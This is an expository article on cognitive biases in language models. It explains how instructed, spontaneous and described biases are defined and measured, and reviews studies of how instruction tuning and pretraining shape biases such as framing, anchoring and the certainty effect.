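# Instructed cognitive bias in language models

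## What is a cognitive bias in a language model, and what does it mean to instruct one?

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgement or choice caused by something that should not matter, such as the wording of a question or the presence of an irrelevant option. Psychologists have documented such shifts in people since the 1970s. Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show some of the same shifts when researchers give them the same experiments. A prompt can also instruct a model to be biased, and instructed cognitive bias is the bias the model then shows. This matters because social scientists increasingly use models in place of human subjects, and models without human biases would simulate people poorly.

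A road safety task in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) illustrates the difference. Pilli and Nallur adapted it from 1988 experiments by the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser. In its plain form, a highway safety commission must divide a research budget between safer cars and safer interstate highways. The commission can give 60% to cars and 40% to highways, or split the money evenly.

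The next form adds a trigger by stating that the commission currently spends about 60% on cars and 40% on highways. The choice is now between keeping this budget and moving ten points from cars to highways, so the two possible budgets are the same as before. If people, or a model over many runs, pick 60/40 more often here than in the plain form, they show a bias towards the status quo.

The last form keeps the trigger and adds an instruction before it. The model is told that it is a human participant in a study and that it should "Be highly susceptible to cognitive biases", including status quo bias, and "lean into intuitive, sometimes irrational judgments".

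Researchers call the plain form the control and the triggered form the treatment. Pilli and Nallur also wrote a mirror-image treatment, in which the even split is the present budget, to help distinguish attachment to the present budget from a preference for car safety. They wrote another control with the two options in reverse order to help detect a habit of picking whichever comes first.

### A pattern of answers

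*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes cognitive biases as regular departures from rational choice in response to "supposedly irrelevant" factors. Some of these factors may be relevant after all. An existing budget may be a sign that somebody once had good reasons for it, in which case keeping it is not foolish. Designers of experiments try to rule out rational reasons for keeping the status quo. In another task by Samuelson and Zeckhauser, reprinted in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991), the subject inherits a portfolio with much of the money already in a moderate-risk company, and the text adds that taxes and commissions on any change are insignificant. The road budget task has no such line, so a preference for the present budget there is somewhat weaker evidence of irrationality.

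Four biases recur in the experiments on models:

- Framing is a shift of preference when the same facts come in different words, as when a plan that saves 25 of 100 people trapped in a tunnel becomes a plan under which 75 die.
- Anchoring is the pull of an initial number on a later estimate, even when the number is arbitrary.
- Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is the current arrangement.
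- Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size.

The definition of framing goes back to Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*. The four biases are not fully independent. Kahneman and colleagues treat status quo bias as a consequence of loss aversion, since the disadvantages of leaving the present state weigh more heavily than the advantages. They estimate that losses weigh about twice as much as gains for small and moderate sums of money. However, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, cite recent studies that dispute whether people are loss averse on average. When a model's bias is called "human-like", the human bias used for comparison is therefore sometimes in dispute.

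Psychologists have proposed mental processes to explain these patterns in people. In the classic account of anchoring, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people start from a given number and adjust too little. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked subjects whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel landed on 10 and 45% when it landed on 65. In a companion experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 and 512 among those who saw the same factors in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated.

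A language model might produce the same gap between the two products without multiplying anything, by reproducing an association from its training text, which contains much writing about these experiments. Pilli and Nallur grant that this could explain their own results, and that a model can reproduce a bias without simulating the human process behind it. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) likewise leaves open whether such patterns are human-like responses or distinct properties of model behaviour. Researchers can still study these biases because they define them by the model's answers. Liu, Shang and Jin (2025), whose *CoBRA* toolkit sets the biases of simulated people, state that they identify a bias by measurable patterns in a model's responses and make no claim that its internal representations contain the corresponding human bias.

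### Two senses of "instructed"

Developers build a chatbot in stages. A pretrained model has learned only to predict text, by training on a very large amount of it. When asked a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, as Itzhak and colleagues saw in early trials for *Instructed to Bias*. They therefore compared the probabilities the model assigned to each candidate answer, such as "Option 1" or "Option 2", instead of relying on the text it generated.

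Instruction tuning is further training on examples of instructions and good responses. After it, a model that receives a question usually answers it.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses to the same prompt, and the developers train the model to produce the kind of response that people rank highly. OpenAI researchers described the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

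A system prompt is text that tells a trained model how to behave, without any further training. The developer or operator sets it before the user writes anything. It can be as generic as "You are a helpful assistant", which Itzhak and colleagues gave to GPT-4. An instruction to be biased can go in the system prompt or in the user's own message, where Pilli and Nallur put theirs.

"Instructed" can therefore refer to a model's training or to its prompt. In the title *Instructed to Bias*, it refers to training. Itzhak and colleagues compared pretrained models with versions that had gone through instruction tuning or RLHF, and found more bias in most of the tuned versions, although none of the prompts asked for bias. From here on, "instructed bias" means bias that the prompt tells the model to show. Readers can easily confuse the two senses and mistake a finding about training for one about obedience.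 The senses are also connected, since instruction tuning is what makes a model likely to follow instructions in its prompt.

### Spontaneous, instructed and described bias

Bias is spontaneous when the prompt neither asks for it nor describes it. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) give a typical test for anchoring in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. Under the control prompt, the model chooses an allocation level for some purpose. The treatment prompt first adds the question, "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" If the model allocates more after that question, it has anchored on the 74%, and the bias is spontaneous because neither prompt mentions anchoring.

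An instructed bias is one that a prompt tells a language model to show. The prompt template in *CoBRA* begins "Pretend you have", names a bias and sets its level as a percentage, in steps of five. For authority bias, 0% means never trusting authority figures and 100% means always trusting them. A complete prompt might tell the model to pretend it has authority bias at level 60% out of 100% and to act with precisely this level.

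With described bias, the model is given a description of other people behaving in a biased way but isn't instructed to do the same. Yechiam and Tarabeih invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the model that "people were found to prefer 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas", along with similar reports. They then asked the model to choose between a lottery, which paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances, and a sure amount in one of the currencies. Favouring Tenits might be reasonable in this case, because so many people could have an unstated reason for liking them. The researchers therefore ran another version in which people preferred 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Since the currencies are equal in value, that choice is no evidence that people like Tenits more, and a model that still favours Tenits has picked up a preference that the people described never showed.

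Prompts do not always fit neatly into one category, so a prompt's exact wording matters more than the label a study gives it. In a later experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih gave models the abstract of a scientific paper on loss aversion and told them to answer "using *only* the information provided below". This prompt describes a bias and also orders the model to rely on that description, so it falls between described and instructed bias. In another case, Pilli and Nallur asked a model to answer as naturally as a human participant would in everyday life. Their prompt names no bias, so any bias in the answers counts as spontaneous, but asking a model to act human may implicitly ask it to make human errors.

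### Measuring the bias and the effect of the order

Every test of this kind has a target, the answer that a biased person would give more often in the treatment than in the control. The bias score is the difference between the two rates:

$$B = P(\text{target} \mid \text{treatment}) - P(\text{target} \mid \text{control})$$

A model that picks the target in 90% of treatment prompts and 70% of control prompts scores 0.20. Scores range from −1 to 1. Zero means the trigger made no difference, and a negative score means it pushed choices in the opposite direction from the bias known in people.

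A model can get a clear bias score for reasons unrelated to the bias. In tests of the decoy effect, the treatment adds a third product that is plainly worse than the target, which tends to make the target look better to human buyers. If the experimenters balanced the order of the products, a model that always picked the last one would choose the target in half of the two-product controls and a third of the three-product treatments. It would score about −0.17 while ignoring price and quality. Itzhak and colleagues found that the pretrained version of GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, and it scored −0.15 and −0.17 on their two decoy tests.

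To find out what an order does to a bias, researchers need the score with the order and the score without it. The instruction effect is the difference:

$$\text{instruction effect} = B_{\text{instructed}} - B_{\text{uninstructed}}$$

This requires four sets of answers: control and treatment, each with and without the instruction. An invented example shows why all four are needed. Suppose a model is given the road budget task, the target is the 60/40 budget, and the instruction is to be highly susceptible to status quo bias.

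| Invented figures | Target chosen in control | Target chosen in treatment | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the order | 50% | 60% | 0.10 |
| With the order | 80% | 90% | 0.10 |

The instruction moved the answers by 30 percentage points in both columns, so the bias score stayed at 0.10 and the instruction effect is zero. An experimenter who ran only the treatment would see the target rise from 60% to 90% and conclude that the instruction had made the model much more biased toward the status quo. The control rules that out, because its text mentions no current budget and the 60/40 option gained just as much there. If the control had stayed at 50% while the treatment rose to 90%, the bias score would have been 0.40 and the instruction effect 0.30.

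If the order drove the model to the target every time, in both control and treatment, the score would fall to zero and the instruction effect would be −0.10, as though the order had cured the bias. The choice of measure also matters. Pilli and Nallur report Cohen's h, a statistic for the difference between two proportions that gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the gap in the invented example is 0.20 without the order and 0.28 with it, so the same answers would count as a modest increase in bias. *CoBRA* uses an index from 0 to 4 that averages how strongly the model leans towards the biased answers. One of its two authority tests measures how far the model agrees with claims from experts and institutions, but doesn't subtract a control in which the claim is unattributed. An order that made the model more agreeable in general would therefore also raise the index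 on that test.

A prompt with no instruction is not always the fairest baseline, because any added text can change a model's answers. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested eight models with no user message before the decision, with a neutral message and with a biased one. The difference between no message and the neutral message shows the effect of having a message at all, and the difference between the neutral and biased messages shows the effect of the content. The neutral message alone raised measured bias in seven of the models and lowered it in the other. A neutral baseline also suits tests of instructed bias. Pilli and Nallur's plainest prompt, "You are a participant in a research study", is a better comparison for their instruction to be biased than no added text.

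Compliance is separate from both changed output and changed bias, because it depends on what the instruction asked for. The invented model above was told to be more susceptible to status quo bias and did not become so, although its answers changed. If it had been told to favour spending on car safety, the same figures would show that it did much of what it was told. A changed bias does not prove compliance either. A model that is told to show a bias at 50% but shows it at the maximum has changed its bias without following the instruction. A bias score cannot change unless some answers change, but answers can change while the score stays the same, and neither change proves that the model did what it was told.

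## How biased are instruction-tuned models when nobody asks them to be?

Instruction-tuned models show some human-like biases even when the prompt neither requests nor mentions them. How much they show varies with the bias, the model and the measurement method. A study that Itzhak and colleagues posted in 2023 and published in 2024 prompted much of this research. They compared pretrained and tuned models on the decoy effect, the certainty effect and belief bias.

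### The tasks

In the decoy task, a model chooses between a cheaper product and a higher-quality one. Brand 1 might cost $130 with a quality rating of 40, and Brand 2 $350 with a rating of 60. The treatment adds a decoy, such as a third brand at $440 with a rating of 50. The decoy is worse than Brand 2 on both price and quality but better than Brand 1 on quality, so it should draw choices towards Brand 2. Since a decoy can favour either product, there are two scores, "decoy expensive" and "decoy cheaper".

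Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. The control uses invented words, as in "All zint are thade and some thade are snaff, so some zint are snaff." This is invalid because the thade that are snaff may not include any zint. The treatment keeps the form but uses real objects, as in "All diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent." This argument is also invalid, but its conclusion is true, which makes it easier to accept. Itzhak and colleagues scored valid and invalid arguments separately. A weakness of their comparison is that the treatment changes familiarity as well as believability, and familiar words might make an argument easier to follow.

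The researchers wrote templates by hand and filled in the products, prices and objects automatically. The decoy tasks covered frying pans, phones, cars and real estate, at prices from $9.99 to $500,000. They presented the options in every possible order. This produced 432 control and 5,184 treatment prompts for the decoy effect, 336 control and 504 treatment prompts for the certainty effect, and 672 of each for belief bias.

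### Why the certainty effect is a bias and caution is not

The certainty effect is people's tendency to give extra weight to an outcome that is sure to happen. The models faced two choices, adapted from a 1979 experiment by Kahneman and Tversky:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 20% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 |
| Treatment | 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,000 for sure |

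Option A has the higher average payout in both the control ($800 against $750) and the treatment ($3,200 against $3,000). People in the original experiment tended to choose A in the control and B in the treatment.

There is nothing irrational about taking the sure $3,000. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, allows people to value money in their own way, as long as they weigh each value by its probability. Let $u$ be the value a person places on a prize, with $u(0) = 0$. That person takes the sure $3,000 if

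$$u(3000) > 0.8\,u(4000)$$

The treatment is the control with both chances of winning multiplied by four. Dividing both sides by four therefore gives the condition for choosing B in the control:

$$0.25\,u(3000) > 0.2\,u(4000)$$

So anyone who chooses B in the treatment should also choose B in the control. Suppose a cautious person values money by its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the last. The sure $3,000 is then worth about 54.8 and the gamble 50.6. In the control, B is worth 13.7 and A 12.6. This person picks B both times, while someone who cares only about the average payout picks A both times. Neither has made a mistake, but it is inconsistent to pick A in the control and B in the treatment.

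Itzhak and colleagues describe a rational agent as one who picks the option with the highest expected value, which would make a cautious person irrational. This definition doesn't distort their measurement, because the bias score subtracts how often the model picks B in the control. A model that was merely cautious would pick B often in both conditions and score about zero.

Noise is a more serious problem. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) discusses how random choice can imitate this reversal, which economists call the common ratio effect. The difference in value between the options is four times smaller in the control, so under some models, random error affects that choice more. With a standard S-shaped error curve (the logistic), a person who follows expected utility theory apart from such errors and picks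 the sure $3,000 in 80% of choices would pick B in the control only about 59% of the time. The bias score would then be 0.21 without any certainty effect, and with this curve it could reach about 0.27.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend a stricter test, which requires the majority choice to flip. When they applied it to 143 human experiments from an earlier survey, 41% showed the common ratio effect and 7% showed the reverse effect. By the survey's own count, 78% were consistent with the common ratio effect. People therefore show this bias less regularly than the classic example suggests.

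### Scores before and after tuning

The models came from three families. DaVinci is the pretrained version of OpenAI's GPT-3, DaVinci-002 is an instruction-tuned successor, and DaVinci-003 also went through RLHF. The other pairs were Google's T5 and Flan-T5, in their 11-billion-parameter versions, and Mistral 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) Itzhak and colleagues obtained these bias scores:

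| Model | Tuned? | Decoy expensive | Decoy cheaper | Certainty | Belief, valid | Belief, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci | No | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 | Yes | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | Yes | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | No | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | Yes | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
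| Mistral | No | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral Instruct | Yes | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every tuned model scored higher on certainty and belief than its pretrained counterpart. Two of those increases, in certainty from T5 to Flan-T5 and in belief-valid from DaVinci to DaVinci-002, were not statistically significant.

DaVinci-003's certainty score of 0.67 is strong evidence of a real reversal. To score that high, the model must have picked the sure option in at least 67% of treatment prompts and its counterpart in at most 33% of controls, so its majority choice flipped. The other tuned models scored between 0.17 and 0.29, which is close to what noise alone could produce. These models always gave their most likely answer, so their choices weren't random, but changes in wording, prizes or option order can tip a close choice much as randomness would.

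The decoy results are much less clear. Five of the eight scores for tuned models are below zero. DaVinci's scores were negative because it tended to choose the last option, as explained in the previous section. Flan-T5 already chose the more expensive product in nearly 100% of controls, so the decoy could not make that choice more common. Its score fell to −0.18 because it sometimes chose the decoy when the decoy was even more expensive. Neither result is much evidence of whether these models are susceptible to the decoy effect.

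Itzhak and colleagues also tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4. They had no access to its pretrained version, so they could measure only the finished model's bias. GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose, so they put one unrelated question and answer before each task to show the format. It scored 0.38 on decoy expensive, 0.05 on decoy cheaper, 0.20 on certainty, and 0.15 and 0.41 on belief. With the same format, DaVinci-003 scored 0.00, 0.03, 0.43, 0.20 and 0.47, in the same order. GPT-4 was less biased on certainty and belief but far more biased by the expensive decoy.

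### Did the pretrained models get a fair test?

The researchers tested the pretrained and tuned models slightly differently. They read the tuned models' answers from generated text, but scored the pretrained models by the likelihood of each possible answer. To correct for each pretrained model's general tendency to favor certain answers, they compared each answer's likelihood with its likelihood after the bare prompt "Answer:".

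This difference probably does not explain the whole gap. In small trials, Itzhak and colleagues applied the same correction to tuned models and got similar results. Likelihoods can also reveal bias in models without instruction tuning. *Anchors in the Machine* computed the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% in GPT-2 and five other small open models. A higher anchor mostly raised the average answer.

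A bigger worry is that some pretrained models may not have engaged with the task at all. Imagine a model that responds to the content of a two-option question in a fraction $q$ of cases and otherwise picks at random. Its measured score would be

$$B_{\text{measured}} = q \times B_{\text{engaged}}$$

where $B_{\text{engaged}}$ is its bias score in the cases where it does respond to the content. With an engaged score of 0.60 and $q$ of 0.1, it would score only 0.06. A habit such as always choosing the last option has the same effect when the order is balanced. DaVinci had this habit in the decoy tasks, and if it behaved the same way in the certainty task, it would have scored exactly the 0.00 in the table. A score near zero can therefore mean that a model resisted the trigger or that it never took the trigger in.

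The researchers partly tested this by giving pretrained models a few examples of unrelated choices, such as between a white shirt and a black one, to teach them the format. Most scores stayed low, but Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 that Mistral Instruct scored without examples. At least in this case, the pretrained model could already show the bias, and the original test had missed it. Examples also raised Mistral Instruct's certainty score, so a gap between the two may remain.

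The belief task has correct answers, so we can compare bias with ability. From DaVinci to DaVinci-002 to DaVinci-003, accuracy and bias rose together. A model may need some competence to show this bias, since it has to follow the argument well enough to answer and know enough about diamonds for the conclusion to seem true. The pattern did not continue with GPT-4, which was 84% accurate and had lower belief scores than DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003.

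The study gives good evidence that several tuned models were biased, but weaker evidence that their pretrained versions were not. The second point matters because it would help show whether tuning creates biases or brings out ones already present after pretraining. Later cross-tuning experiments address that question more directly.

### Larger surveys

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on eight biases and collected about 2.9 million answers. Psychologists wrote 220 scenarios, which the researchers turned into 27,500 prompts by varying the details and the amount of guidance. The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba. It was 17.9% for GPT-4.1, about 26% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 27% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

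These percentages measure how often a model gave the answer labelled biased, with no control subtracted, so they are not bias scores. One example offers a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The researchers count the sure 100 as biased because the gamble is worth 150 coins on average. But as the certainty example showed, a single cautious choice is consistent with expected utility theory. In a framing example, one surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and another an 83% success rate. A model that picks the second may have been swayed by the positive wording, or it may have failed to convert 11% mortality into 89% success. A model that guessed would also give many biased answers, up to half on questions with two options. The 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B may therefore reflect weak ability as much as bias.

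Knipper and colleagues conclude that models above 32 billion parameters can reduce bias by up to 39.5%. That figure equals the gap between o4-mini and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which differ in much more than size, and OpenAI has not published o4-mini's size. Comparing models within one family is more informative. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of biased answers fell from 57.3% at 0.5 billion parameters to 38.9% at 7 billion and 30.6% at 32 billion, and was still 30.6% at 72 billion. Across all models, size explained at most 20% of the variation in resistance to any one bias, and less than 1% for representativeness (judging by resemblance to a stereotype).

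More detailed prompts helped a little overall. The shortest prompts drew biased answers 39.0% of the time and the most detailed 34.5%. The effect depended heavily on the bias:

- For availability bias, in which vivid or easily remembered examples distort estimates of risk, the rate fell from 27.8% to as low as 12.9%.
- For overattribution, which means blaming behaviour on character when circumstances may explain it, the rate rose from 33.3% to as high as 47.7%. This is a larger increase than the maximum of 8.8% given in the study's abstract.

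Knipper and colleagues suggest that the extra detail drew attention to the misleading parts of the overattribution scenarios. Some of the longer prompts also asked for objective or accurate answers, so the improvement on other biases may come partly from that request. The shortest prompts come closest to measuring spontaneous bias. Models gave biased answers to those prompts 55.8% of the time for representativeness and 52.7% for framing, but 13.0% for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

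An earlier survey did use controls, and it found no clear link between bias and model size or general ability. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) ran 30,000 tests of 30 biases on 20 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. It measured how far a model's answer moved between control and treatment, relative to the larger of the two answers. Average scores were 0.41 for framing and 0.39 for anchoring. In the tests of status quo bias, the models tended to favour change. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, looked surprisingly unbiased, but it also failed to choose an option in 33% of tests. Low ability can therefore look like low bias in tests with a control, although it can look like high bias in tests without one.

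Part of the disagreement about size may come from mixing different kinds of bias. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) separated questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, from questions about beliefs, such as estimates of probability. They tested models from 2023 and 2024, asking each model every question 100 times. Larger and newer models were more human-like on preferences and more rational on beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly gave the typical human answer to five of six preference questions, but the rational answer to all ten belief questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only two of the ten belief questions correctly. The questions came from well-known psychology experiments, so larger models may also have remembered more of the published answers.

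Few of these studies ran people and models through the same experiment. The shopping experiments in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) did include a human comparison. Across 17 models and more than 80,000 trials, ratings, prices and persuasive nudges affected the models' purchases much more than people's. Price is a good reason to choose a product, and a rating often is too, so the response to nudges is the clearest sign of bias here.

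### The newest tests and reasoning models

Framing can still have a very large effect on recent models. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, tested 82 models from 11 families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. The models voted in a scenario where anyone who picks A survives, while those who pick B die unless enough others also pick B. One version stated the danger of B directly, and the other stressed that everyone survives if most people pick B. Each model answered each version 20 times. The share of B answers was 4.3% in the first version and 68.8% in the second. The increase was 100 percentage points for the three Mistral models but a statistically insignificant 10 for the three DeepSeek models.

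Wang and Zhang treat the two versions as logically equivalent, but the second does not explicitly state that A is always safe. The best choice also depends on how others vote. If the cooperative wording makes them more likely to pick B, B becomes safer, and the wording is a legitimate reason to switch. The result shows that models are extremely sensitive to wording, though some of that sensitivity may be reasonable.

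Knipper and colleagues found that reasoning models, which produce intermediate text before answering, had a clear advantage over standard models mainly in resisting framing. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, gave biased answers to 18.2% of framing questions, compared with 39.8% for Qwen2.5-32B, a standard model of the same size from the same developer. In an exploratory comparison by Wang and Zhang, the change of wording raised the share of B answers by 25 percentage points for models with visible reasoning and by 76 points for those without it. The two groups contained different models, so reasoning may not be the cause.

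A more controlled test found no such benefit. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, published in October 2026, compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions from four families:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without reasoning
- GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning
- DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3
- the reasoning and standard versions of Qwen3

The test used 30 items from the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. Kraishan measured how far the treatment moved the average answer, as a share of the answer scale. The reasoning models' answers moved slightly more, by 0.031, but the difference was not statistically significant. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias either, but the range of reasoning lengths was narrow. Claude averaged about 440 to 620 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning and GPT-5.1 fewer than 120, so the test provides little evidence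 about the effect of long deliberation.

Only anchoring appeared in the human direction, with an average shift of 0.163. Framing was clearly in the opposite direction, at −0.336. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (investing more in a failing course because of what one has already invested) also went against the human pattern in all seven models, though not reliably across items. Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have pushed models past neutrality. The framing result is hard to reconcile with the 2024 survey, in which framing was strongly positive on items from the same benchmark. Newer models may behave differently, but with five items per bias, a few unusual items or a difference in scoring could push every model in the same direction. Running these 30 items on one of the models from the 2024 survey would help distinguish these explanations.

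Anchoring is the spontaneous bias with the most consistent support so far in tuned models. It appeared in both the 2024 survey and the October 2026 test, and in both reasoning and non-reasoning models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were about a year old when Kraishan published, so even this result may not describe the newest models.

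## Does instruction tuning create these biases or bring out what pretraining left?

Tuning probably brings out biases more than it creates them, although the main experiment on this question used small models and did not test RLHF. Three explanations could account for the higher bias scores of tuned models, and they predict different things:

- The instruction data contain the bias. People wrote many of the example responses, so human biases may have found their way in. If so, models tuned on the same data should end up with similar biases, whichever pretrained model they started from.
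- Pretraining leaves the bias in the model, and tuning makes it visible. If so, tuned versions of one pretrained model should have similar biases, whichever instruction data the developers used.
- The differences are noise. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples. If that is all, repeating the same tuning should change the biases as much as switching the data or the pretrained model does.

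Itzhak and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They distinguish observed bias, which appears in a model's answers, from latent bias, a hypothetical pattern that a model acquires in pretraining and may not express until after tuning. They can't measure latent bias directly, so they infer it from what tuned versions of the same pretrained model have in common.

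### Swapping the instruction data

The experiment needed two pretrained models that had public instruction data and whose biases moved in opposite directions after tuning. If both had moved the same way, swapping their instruction data would have shown little. Itzhak and colleagues chose T5-11B and OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. After tuning, belief-valid bias went from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5 and from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo. The tuned OLMo therefore accepted valid arguments less often when their conclusions were believable. Certainty bias also rose in T5, while in OLMo it fell from 0.00 to −0.13.

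The original developers had tuned T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks, and OLMo on Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations between users and assistants. Itzhak and colleagues tuned each pretrained model on each dataset, which they call cross-tuning. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds (numbers that fix the chance elements of training), making 12 models. They scored every model on 32 biases, including the 30 in Malberg and colleagues' benchmark plus the certainty effect and belief-valid bias.

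To save computing power, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Models retuned on their original datasets recovered at least 85% of the original tuning's improvement on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

### How much changes by chance

The choice of seed affected the bias scores quite a lot. The standard deviation between seeds, averaged over the biases, ranged from 0.08 to 0.13 across the four combinations. Itzhak and colleagues consider this moderate, and it was only slightly larger than the variation in MMLU subject scores. But most of the bias scores were also small. For OLMo tuned on Tulu-2, the average absolute score was about 0.11 and the average standard deviation was 0.10. That combination's three status quo scores were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27, so a researcher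 who trained only one model could have reported a clear bias in either direction.

Averaging over the three seeds gave more stable results. The averages correlated with the scores of the original tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. These correlations are too high for the patterns to be pure noise, but they account for only about a quarter to a third of the variation between biases. Most earlier evidence comes from comparing one pretrained model with one tuned version. Such a comparison is therefore weak evidence about any single bias unless the difference is large.

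### Does the pattern follow the model or the data?

The averages for four of the biases show what the swap can reveal:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, valid | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Certainty | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Belief-valid bias clearly followed the pretrained model. Changing the instruction data moved it by 0.03 at most, while changing the pretrained model moved it by about 0.3. Framing behaved similarly. Loss aversion followed the instruction data instead, since it was positive in both models after Tulu-2 and slightly negative in both after Flan. With 32 biases and this much noise, a case like that could arise by chance, but we would also expect it if instruction data shaped some biases and not others.

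To compare whole patterns, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a vector, a point in 32-dimensional space. Models with similar biases lie close together. They grouped the points by pretrained model and then by instruction data, and measured which grouping was tighter. One of their measures, the silhouette score, is calculated for each model as

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

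where $a$ is the model's average distance from the others in its own group and $b$ is its average distance from those in the other group. The average of $s$ over all models is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. A more detailed version of the test used 6,000 scores per model, one for each of 200 scenarios for 30 biases.

| Grouping | Silhouette, 32 scores | Silhouette, 6,000 scores |
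|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The k-means algorithm sorted the models into two groups using their detailed scores, with no information about how they were trained. The groups matched the pretrained model each one was built on, with two exceptions.

Pretraining therefore mattered more than instruction data, but the groups overlapped heavily. With 32 scores, models built on the same pretrained model were about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4% for models that shared instruction data. Grouping by instruction data was also statistically significant on the detailed scores. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the primary source of the biases, which fits the ranking. Their claim that tuning makes only minor adjustments is harder to support,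 because so much of the variation follows neither factor.

T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining text, and any of these differences could produce the grouping. A check on six models that other groups had tuned from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B partly addresses this, since those two pretrained models are much more alike. The six were fully tuned, without LoRA, on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Grouping them by pretrained model gave a silhouette score of 0.096, compared with 0.014 for grouping by instruction data. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so the split by pretrained model would score best one time in ten by chance.

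### How tuned models can still be more biased

This can be consistent with the earlier finding that tuned models are more biased than pretrained ones if pretraining fixes the pattern across biases, including their direction, and tuning changes the pattern's strength. The original Flan-T5 scored 0.50 on belief-valid bias and 0.86 on status quo bias. The versions that Itzhak and colleagues made from the same pretrained model, using LoRA and about 2% of the Flan examples, averaged 0.10 and 0.19. Lighter tuning may have brought out less of the bias, although the status quo scores also varied widely between seeds. Tuning can also weaken a bias. Kraishan cites research by Hagendorff and colleagues in which intuitive errors of earlier GPT models faded or disappeared in ChatGPT.

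However, cross-tuning can't show that the bias was already there before tuning. OLMo's belief-valid score started slightly above zero and T5's slightly below, and neither predicted the direction the score would take after tuning. Each pretrained model may have had a latent bias that the test missed, or neither may have had one and the two may have learned different habits from the same examples. Either possibility would make the results group by pretrained model.

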